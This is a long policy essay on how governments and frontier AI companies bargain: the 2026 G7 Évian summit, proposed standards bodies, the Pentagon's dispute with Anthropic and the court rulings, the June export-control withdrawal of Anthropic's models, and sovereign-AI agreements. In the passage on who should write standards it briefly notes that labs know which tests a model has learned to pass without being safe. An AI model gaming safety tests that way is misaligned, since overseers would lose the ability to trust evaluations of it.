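Hassabis and Altman also seemed to differ over the labs' role. Hassabis wanted the leading labs to support the standards body, whereas Altman warned against giving labs too much control. He did not say how his forum would keep them from dominating it. Few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, so the forum would have to get much of its expert analysis from the labs.

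Mensch objected to American leadership itself. He told POLITICO that a company can "become unassailable" in other countries by owning and enforcing the standards. He has an interest too, because Mistral would have to meet tests that its larger American rivals had helped to design, but his point still holds for any company that owns and enforces the standards. Gomez, whose company is also outside the leading group, urged the democracies to make sure they produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable.

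### How the leaders answered

Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it". He added that the United States was ahead of China. He did not publicly commit his government to leading a standards body, which matters more than any other leader's praise because all three proposals depended on him.

CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead a coalition. That position would make sense for Canada, whose AI industry is much smaller than that of its neighbor, the largest in the world. Constantin noted that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

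Macron accepted the need for common standards but criticised the American order as "strictly nationalist". He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reports in *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos* that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly for cyberdefence. Macron expected progress on access within weeks.

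Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "We test planes before flying them," Reuters quoted her as saying. Her comparison implies stricter oversight than anything the executives proposed, because aviation authorities can ground a plane. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about protecting finance, telecommunications and electricity from cyberattacks and said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, agreed that standards were urgently needed but reportedly spent more time on public consent, which he thought governments would lose if they failed to protect children and free speech while advancing AI.

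### What the leaders signed

The leaders adopted nine statements at Évian, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking, but none on the governance of frontier AI.

A paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) comes closest to taking up the technology companies' proposals. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors and representatives of financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices. The text includes none of the companies' proposals for a standards body, testing forum or trusted-partner scheme, but the later talks give them more access to finance officials.

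The phrase "common standards" does appear in another document, the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. There the leaders supported common methods for assessing how AI models affect the safety of under-18s. Bitter quoted the phrase without that limit, as though the leaders had agreed to common assessments of AI models in general.

Macron said the leaders had agreed to more than they put in writing. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), he described an agreement to build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards and share information about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. As host, Macron had good reason to present the summit as a success, and Trump did not mention the platform in his public remarks that day.

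Even so, the absence of the executives' ideas from the written statements is weak evidence that the leaders rejected them. Negotiators had worked on the texts for months, and the lunch took place on the last afternoon, too late for a speech to change much. The statements are equally weak evidence that the executives influenced anyone. The G7 already had its code of conduct for AI developers, and France and Canada had backed an international AI partnership housed at the OECD, an economic research and policy body whose members are mostly rich countries. The French government could have wanted a platform for standards without hearing the idea from Altman.

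### The case for enforceable standards

Two weeks after the summit, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, criticised the proposals as self-serving. It argued that the companies' real concern was to avoid different rules in each country, which would break up a single profitable market. Kirton, who was far more hopeful about the lunch, had also written beforehand that large technology firms did not want to meet eight sets of national regulations.

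The commentary nevertheless recommended accepting the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society (such as charities, unions and consumer organisations) should help write the standards. The standards should also be enforceable, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard whenever following it becomes expensive. On this view, purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting.

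Brookings wanted the standards to cover companies' market behavior as well. Companies might have to let outside developers connect to their models, keep computing power open to others and submit to audits. These measures would mostly address a lack of competition and do little about the cyberattacks and weapons that worried people at the lunch. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are donors, but either company is unlikely to have asked for this argument.

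The charge of self-interest is fair, since common tests would save the companies money, but the tests could also help a small country that cannot afford to test models itself. How demanding the tests are matters more than whether the companies benefit. Brookings also treated the three proposals as a single offer to share oversight with the companies, which describes Hassabis's plan better than Altman's.

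Kirton's figures offer some support for voluntary agreements. By the count he cited, G7 members complied with 74% of their past summit commitments on AI and quantum technology, and the United States with 76%. But governments choose commitments they expect to keep, and the figures measure only what governments did. They provide little evidence about whether OpenAI or Google would delay a profitable model because of a voluntary test.

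### How money-laundering and banking rules get compliance

Brookings pointed to two financial bodies as models for an enforceable AI standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks. Neither can pass laws or impose fines, and they get compliance in different ways.

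The FATF puts pressure on countries to follow its recommendations, which governments write into national law. It sends assessors from other countries to examine both the laws and how well they work. It can put a country with serious failings on a public "grey list", and the country then has to carry out an agreed plan to get off it. In the worst cases, such as North Korea, the FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures. Most countries with failings are never blacklisted, although Brookings wrote that noncompliance meant blacklisting.

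The system works because nearly every country needs foreign banks. A listing hurts a country because these banks then check its payments more closely, which costs time and money, and some stop doing business there. Turkey was on the grey list from October 2021 until June 2024 and tightened its controls to get off.

The Basel Committee relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. The current standards, known as Basel III, require a bank to have common equity, roughly its shareholders' own money, worth at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted for risk. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least €4.5 billion, plus further buffers. Once a country has written this requirement into its own rules, its regulator can stop a bank that falls short from paying dividends and can ultimately take away its licence.

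The committee has much less power over governments that weaken the standards. It reviews their rules and publishes grades. In 2014 it judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

Brookings also wrongly said that the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich industrial countries, set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left banks abroad unpaid. Basel III followed the 2008 crisis. The G7 did create the FATF, in 1989.

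The correct date weakens the comparison with AI. The committee's founders came from countries that already had the power to supervise banks and only needed to coordinate it, whereas governments have much less power over AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models and report to regulators, but the American executive order on AI signed shortly before the summit relied on voluntary testing. A Basel Committee for AI would have little to enforce in the United States, where most frontier companies are based, until the country gave some agency firm powers over them.

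Speed is another difficulty. The FATF issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding, but the Basel Committee took 14 years, until 1988, to agree on its first capital standard. That would be far too slow if the executives' forecasts at Évian are even roughly right.

The trusted-partners idea is closer to the FATF, since a country that met agreed security standards would get access to American models and others might not. This could be effective, because many governments badly want the models. But it would put pressure on the countries that buy AI rather than the companies that sell it, which Brookings wanted to discipline. To put similar pressure on the companies, a large group of countries would have to refuse to buy models that failed the tests and be willing to go without them.

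The two bodies also don't set a precedent for Brookings's other demand, that civil society have a place in setting AI standards. Officials run both bodies and consult banks and the public on drafts, but civil society has no vote in either. Including it may still be a good idea, since AI affects many people who will never be customers of these companies, but anyone arguing for it needs examples from elsewhere.

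Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, argued in an article from the university that governments and companies could use their purchasing rules and contracts to demand certification and incident reports without a G7 agreement. A ministry can do this the next time it buys an AI system. This works less well when the supplier has few rivals, because a ministry that needs a frontier model cannot easily go elsewhere. Garcez was also promoting his own framework, which spreads responsibility across developers, application builders and users. A lab could use that framework to shift some of the blame to its customers.

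### Who knows enough to write the standards

Defenders of the companies' role can reply that governments do not know enough to write these standards alone. Kirton observed that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that all of them were shocked by what Anthropic's Mythos model revealed about their cyberdefences. The labs have access to a new model months before anyone else and know which tests it has learned to pass without being safe.

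This is a good reason to include the companies in the discussions, as Brookings accepted, but not to let them decide what counts as a pass. Leaders are not experts on aircraft or medicines either, so they rely on agencies that employ experts.

Banking shows what can go wrong when regulators rely too much on the industry's knowledge. Under the Basel II standards of 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and so how much capital they needed. The banks knew their loans better than the regulators did, but they also saved money whenever a model produced a low estimate of risk. Reviews after the financial crisis found that banks gave very different figures for similar assets, and the Basel Committee later limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

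An AI company that designs the test for its own product would face the same temptation. Governments can reduce their dependence on AI companies by hiring their own testers, as Britain did for its AI Safety Institute. Testers can find a dangerous ability in a model, but hiring them does not give a government the legal power to keep that model off the market.

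## Who has the upper hand, the government or the company?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, a legal power over sales to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. Less than four months earlier, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from the whole defence industry.

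Much of the difference between the two cases depends on how much of Anthropic's business each measure could stop and whether a court could quickly undo it. The general strength of either side cannot explain the difference, because the same government was dealing with the same company both times.

### What each side holds

| Side | What it controls | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
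| Company | Who may use a model | Sell widely, refuse a customer or release to selected organisations | It needs the revenue, and rivals sell similar models |
| Company | Knowledge of what a model can do | Decide what to tell officials, and how early | Governments can hire their own testers |
| Company | Scarce staff | Offer expertise that ministries lack | Staff can leave for a rival |
| Company | Large investment | Choose where to build data centers | A finished data center cannot move |
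| Government | Export controls | Forbid sales to foreign people or countries | Domestic companies lose customers to foreign rivals |
| Government | Contracts | Buy, refuse to buy or set conditions | Procurement law, and the loss of a useful product |
| Government | Permits | Speed up or hold back building sites and power plants | State and local authorities issue many of them |
| Government | Access to the courts | Enforce orders and prosecute people who disobey | Companies can sue too, and may win |
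| Government | Legislation | Create duties, licences and penalties | It needs a majority and usually takes many months |

A company benefits more from controlling access when it also knows more than officials do. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting outsiders use it in April 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The officials had to rely heavily on Anthropic's word at first, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

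A company has more bargaining power over a government before it invests than after. If it has not yet chosen a site, it can make governments compete for the investment. Once it has spent billions on a data center, it cannot move the building, and the government can raise taxes or tighten conditions. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971, when the usual examples were mines and oil wells. A trained model is different because a company can quickly copy it to computers in another country, unless export controls forbid it.

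### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows the more it wants something A controls and the harder it is to get elsewhere.

Dependence between a government and a company is usually mutual. An air force that flies the F-35 needs Lockheed Martin, and Lockheed needs the air force's money. Each has power over the other, and the advantage goes to whichever needs the other less. A company can therefore be very important to a government and still be in a weak position, if it needs the government even more.

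Emerson also described four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. It can learn to want what the stronger side offers less, find another source, join with others so that the stronger side has no one else to turn to, or give the stronger side something new to want, such as status. Hosts may be doing the last of these, in part, when they seat an executive beside a president. They give up almost nothing, and the executive may become more reluctant to fall out with them.

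### A bargaining example with invented figures

Each side's outside option, meaning what it can still get if talks fail, affects the terms of a deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government and an AI company can create 100 units of value by working together. Without a deal, the government would get 30 from a weaker model, and the company would get 50 by serving other customers. Neither will accept less than its outside option. The two options add up to 80, so a deal produces a gain of 20. If they split the gain equally, each gets 10 on top of its option, so the government ends up with 40 and the company with 60.

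The government then threatens to drive away the company's other customers. If the company believes the threat, its outside option falls from 50 to 10 and the split reverses, with the government getting 60 and the company 40. If a rival supplier then offers the government something worth 60, the government gets 75 and the company 25.

| Situation | Government's option | Company's option | Gain to split | Government gets | Company gets |
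|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After a credible threat | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After a rival supplier also appears | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |

The government's share equals 50 plus half the difference between its option and the company's. The threat doesn't change the value of the deal, which is still 100, but makes failure worse for the company. The equal split is an assumption taken from a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. A more patient negotiator might get more than half.

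The order of events also matters. If the rival had appeared while the company's option was still worth 50, the two sides' options would have totaled 110, which is more than the deal is worth, and they would have done better to part.

A threat also works only to the extent that the company believes it. If the company thinks a court has an even chance of blocking the government from carrying it out, the company's outside option is worth 30 on average, halfway between 10 and 50. The government's option is also worth 30, so the two would split the 100 evenly.

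The example treats each side as one person who wants one thing. A real government has many agencies, and some may want a product that another is trying to ban. Publicity can make compromise harder, because a minister or chief executive who has taken a public stand loses face by dropping it. Employees also matter, since researchers who dislike a contract can resign and join a competitor. The example also assumes that the two sides can divide everything like money, but a promise never to use a model for a certain purpose is much harder to split.

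### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company's July 2025 contract was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would use deadly force without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the limits by technical means.

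In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months, and by the court's account they stayed polite throughout.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who would never have a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. That designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, but his alternative threat treated it as essential. He might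 use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Around the same time, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

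The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### The case for each side

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own rules. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who would make the final decision.

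Officials also argued that no commander could safely plan an operation that depended on calling the company for permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ultimatum expired that the company had no objection to that use.

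In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces real uncertainty when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable, though it applies more strongly to a supplier that can switch off its product than to one that can only complain about a breach of contract.

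Anthropic based its argument on what Claude could and could not do. Amodei told Michael that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued more bluntly that the government could just not buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

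That offer considerably weakens the case for the designation. If other suppliers were as suitable as Hegseth said, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and lost little. Officials who sincerely distrusted Anthropic would also have wanted Claude removed from the products that contractors build for the military, which ending the contract would not have done. But even this concern cannot justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

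### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on March 9.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the government's use of a 2010 procurement law on March 26, and ruled against the government on August 27. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

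Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for constitutionally protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded their authority under the 2010 law. She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

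Justice Department lawyers stressed at a July hearing that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Opacity makes it more important to trust the people who train a model, but every supplier's models are opaque.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under a 2018 supply-chain law while the case continued. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2–1.

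The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an operation fail.

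Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Both courts can be right about the wording of the laws. In September, government lawyers told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

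Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas found that they acted because it refused a contract term. The timing doesn't show who is right, since Amodei refused the term and criticised it publicly on the same day. The wording of the officials' documents favours Lin, because Hegseth in his post and Michael in his memorandum both complained about what the company was saying. But Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished this way, which supports Katsas.

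Every frontier company trains new versions of its models, so every one has the ability that Katsas described. In practice, Anthropic differed from the others because it refused. A buyer can reasonably trust a supplier less after a refusal, but under the majority's reading the law in effect treats refusal as a security risk. This is troubling because it gives the Pentagon a threat to use in all its AI negotiations. In the invented example, every company's option would be closer to 10 than 50 before talks began.

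Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full appeals courts turn down most such requests.

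### Who gave way in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions before the ultimatum and kept the last two afterwards. The Pentagon never dropped its demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It also kept the right to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The administration retreated from Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's contractor boycott only because Lin ordered it to.

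That retreat mattered more to Anthropic than the contract did. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If all the measures had stood, Anthropic expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The measures therefore threatened Anthropic mostly through their effect on other customers, and the court blocked that part within four weeks.

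Anthropic's share sale in November succeeded, so investors clearly did not think that exclusion from the Pentagon would ruin the company. But the sale does not prove that the threat was empty. When government lawyers pointed to the company's rising valuation, Lin answered that her injunction had protected it. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has still cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

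In the invented example, a credible threat makes the company accept worse terms. Here the company did not accept them, and the two sides parted. This is closer to the variant in which the options add up to 110, because the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic had many other customers and a fair chance in court. The restrictions were also hard to compromise on. Anthropic said giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set up the company, and Hegseth said he would not accept a veto from any supplier.

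Other parts of the government kept talking to Anthropic. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 about working together on Mythos, and according to press reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Three days after the appeals ruling, Euronews' *Trump to dine with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei at the White House* (2026) reported that the president planned to dine with Amodei, whose company he had called "radical left". A company that has lost one agency as a customer can still be valuable to the others, which makes it harder for the government to keep up a boycott.

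Employees probably limited both sides' choices, although their effect is hard to measure. Workers at OpenAI and Google, which were among the Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic, filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. If enough of them had refused to work on military projects, Hegseth's claim to have many other suppliers would have been weaker. At Anthropic, some researchers might have left if Amodei had given in, which would have reduced the contract's value to the company.

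### The export-control order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was an updated version of the model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public. Anthropic switched off both for everyone, probably because American export rules can also cover foreigners living in the United States and a company selling over the internet cannot quickly check every user's nationality.

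The directive cited "national security authorities", according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report. Anthropic itself said that the earlier Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, an ability that helps attackers as well as defenders. This was an argument for acting quickly, because a criminal or foreign intelligence service that used a model to find a flaw would still know about the flaw after the model was withdrawn. The government had no law that required permission before release, but it already had export controls.

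Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. The objection was to how the administration did it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", because officials stepped in after the release and had set no rules that a company could have followed beforehand. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". A ban on foreigners was also poorly aimed if the danger was cyberattacks, since an American criminal can use the same model.

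Hostility after the quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials quicker or harsher with Anthropic, but a wish to punish the company again cannot fully explain the order. The government's next move affected OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

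Both sides gave way, starting with Anthropic, which withdrew its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted partners", and the government lifted the controls entirely at the end of June. Customers had both models back on July 1.

Keeping the ban would have caused growing problems for the government too. Macron had complained about it at Évian, and American institutions wanted the models for their own defence; even the Federal Reserve was still asking for access to Mythos in mid-July. Foreign customers who cannot rely on American models also have more reason to try Chinese ones. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a strong new model in July, David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, wrote that "America is tying itself in knots". Nobody outside the administration can say which of these problems, if any, persuaded Lutnick.

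### Why the order worked when the ultimatum failed

Hegseth's ultimatum threatened Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon and to companies connected to it. The June order stopped Anthropic from selling its best products to anyone. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep most of its income while it sued, but a company that defies an export order risks criminal penalties. Under the 2018 law behind most Commerce Department export controls, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

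Courts also offer less protection. The same 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic relied partly on that statute to defeat the Pentagon's measures in California. A company can still argue that an export order violates its constitutional rights, but it would need to show something like the retaliation that Lin found. That would be much harder if officials gave a short security reason and didn't insult the company on social media.

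Even a short ban is costly for a company that earns much of its revenue from its newest models, because competitors may overtake those models within months. If the company sues and takes half a year to win, the victory could come too late to help.

### Does the United States now license frontier models?

Writers with quite different politics concluded that the US government had a de facto system for licensing AI models. By the end of June, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) had taken OpenAI's limited release as showing that Anthropic was not a special case. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued that the executive order Trump signed that month created involuntary pre-approval while claiming to rely on voluntary testing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,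 from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same argument after the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" in August and declined to publish it.

The government arguably already licenses AI models in effect, since companies need its permission before selling them. Officials have stopped the sale of a model once, so a sensible company will ask them before its next release and accept their conditions, whether or not a law requires it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman himself had called for licensing in 2023, so the company probably objected less to licensing in general than to licensing without a law behind it.

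Just Security published the opposing case, which is that the executive order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing, that a president would need authority from Congress to do so, whether in an existing law or a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without it. This is probably right about the executive order, but it is less reassuring about export controls, because Congress did give the executive that power and made it hard to challenge.

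Another reason for caution is that the evidence from June covers only two companies over two weeks. Anthropic had already released its models when the government acted, so that episode resembles a product recall more than a refused licence. OpenAI's limited launch was more like licensing, but the company did not say what would have happened if it had ignored the request.

The critics still seem right about the main point. After June 12, no American frontier company could plan a major release without considering whether officials would stop it. That gives the government structural power over the companies, because it can affect a launch date without asking for a delay. The critics are less convincing when they call the arrangement a system. A proper licensing regime has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, and a company that meets the criteria can expect its licence. Axios' *AI+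 Government* described something looser, a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The lack of published rules gives the government more leverage, because a company that cannot prove it has met the standard has a reason to please officials in other ways. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions that begin as sensible safety measures and end as limits on speech. In the terms of the bargaining example, a company that cannot sell its new model to anyone has an outside option close to zero, whatever the negotiation is officially about. Had this been the case in February, the Pentagon could have made permission for all lawful uses a condition of release, and Amodei would have found it far harder to refuse.

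## How do governments outside the United States deal with AI companies?

No foreign government could have ordered Anthropic to restore the models it withdrew in June 2026. A country can ban a model at home, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT in 2023, but a ban mostly hurts the country's own users. Otherwise, it can offer a frontier company customers, land, electricity and money, or try to depend on the company less.

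Britain and Chile have signed agreements with American companies, and the United Arab Emirates hosts those companies' computers. France and Canada back their own companies, while China's ruling party directs the country's technology firms. All of these governments want "sovereign AI", a phrase many officials use for several different things.

### What "sovereign AI" means

In its weakest sense, sovereign AI means that a country's data stays on servers inside its borders. This makes domestic privacy law easier to apply, but American law can still apply too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without France's consent, though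 he said this had never happened.

Other governments use "sovereign AI" to mean having the computers in their own country. A domestic data center brings tax revenue and some jobs, and the state can inspect it or seize it in an emergency. But the best chips are American designs that need US export approval, and the company renting the data center usually decides which models run there.

Local models are ones that a domestic company or institute has trained. No foreign government can withdraw them, but they are expensive and tend to be weaker than frontier models.

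Local control, the most demanding version, means that the government, or a company that answers to it, decides who may use a system and can keep it running if a foreign supplier leaves. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy of a foreign model on its own machines has a good deal of control without having trained anything, while a country with a huge data center that serves only ChatGPT has very little.

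British officials have used the phrase "sovereign AI" even more loosely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses it to mean that Britain drives research and "participates actively" in developing the technology. A minister also described the government's work with Anthropic as strengthening "sovereign AI capabilities", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. British researchers may learn a lot from that work, but it doesn't give Britain control over Claude.

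### What the agreements contain

| Agreement | Signed or led by | Binding terms | Money or data | Text public? | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary; Dario Amodei | None | Data on how people use Claude; no money | Yes | Work on an assistant for GOV.UK |
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Kyle; Sam Altman | None | Technical information; no money | Yes | No trials after seven months |
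| Britain and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Liz Kendall, technology secretary; Demis Hassabis | None; runs for 36 months | Priority access to models; no money | Yes | "Early phases" for many promises in February 2026 |
| Chile and OpenAI, November 2026 | Ximena Lincolao, science minister | None | No investment or purchases | Company announcement | Too early to judge |
| UAE and the United States, from May 2025 | Both governments; the Emirati company G42 and US partners | Chips in return for investment and fewer Chinese ties | $30 billion for the first phase | Official summaries | First two buildings |

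### Britain's memoranda

Britain has three memoranda of understanding with AI companies, which record what each side intends to do. They are voluntary, and either side can withdraw without penalty. They also leave the government free to buy from any supplier.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers better online services, research with the AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) and use of Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The UK's memorandum with OpenAI covers possible work in justice, defence and education, but it introduces most of its specific ideas with the words "may include". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

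Google DeepMind promised the most. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives British scientists priority access to the company's scientific models and the AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier models. The two sides cannot process personal data without a separate agreement. DeepMind is based in London and is Britain's best-known AI lab, but the other party to the memorandum is an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

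Anthropic has the clearest result so far. The UK government chose it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the state's main website, starting with advice for job seekers. Anthropic calls this one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum and wants civil servants to be able to maintain the system themselves. They may be able to maintain the software around Claude, but only Anthropic can retrain the model.

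OpenAI's memorandum with the UK government had produced no trials after seven months, the government admitted in reply to a freedom-of-information request described in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The request came from an AI consultancy with an interest in finding fault with the government's efforts, but the answer was the government's own. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* reports that an OpenAI model was already being used to sort public responses to consultations by the time of the signing. The government evidently did not need the memorandum for that, and the lack of trials does not show that officials avoid OpenAI's products.

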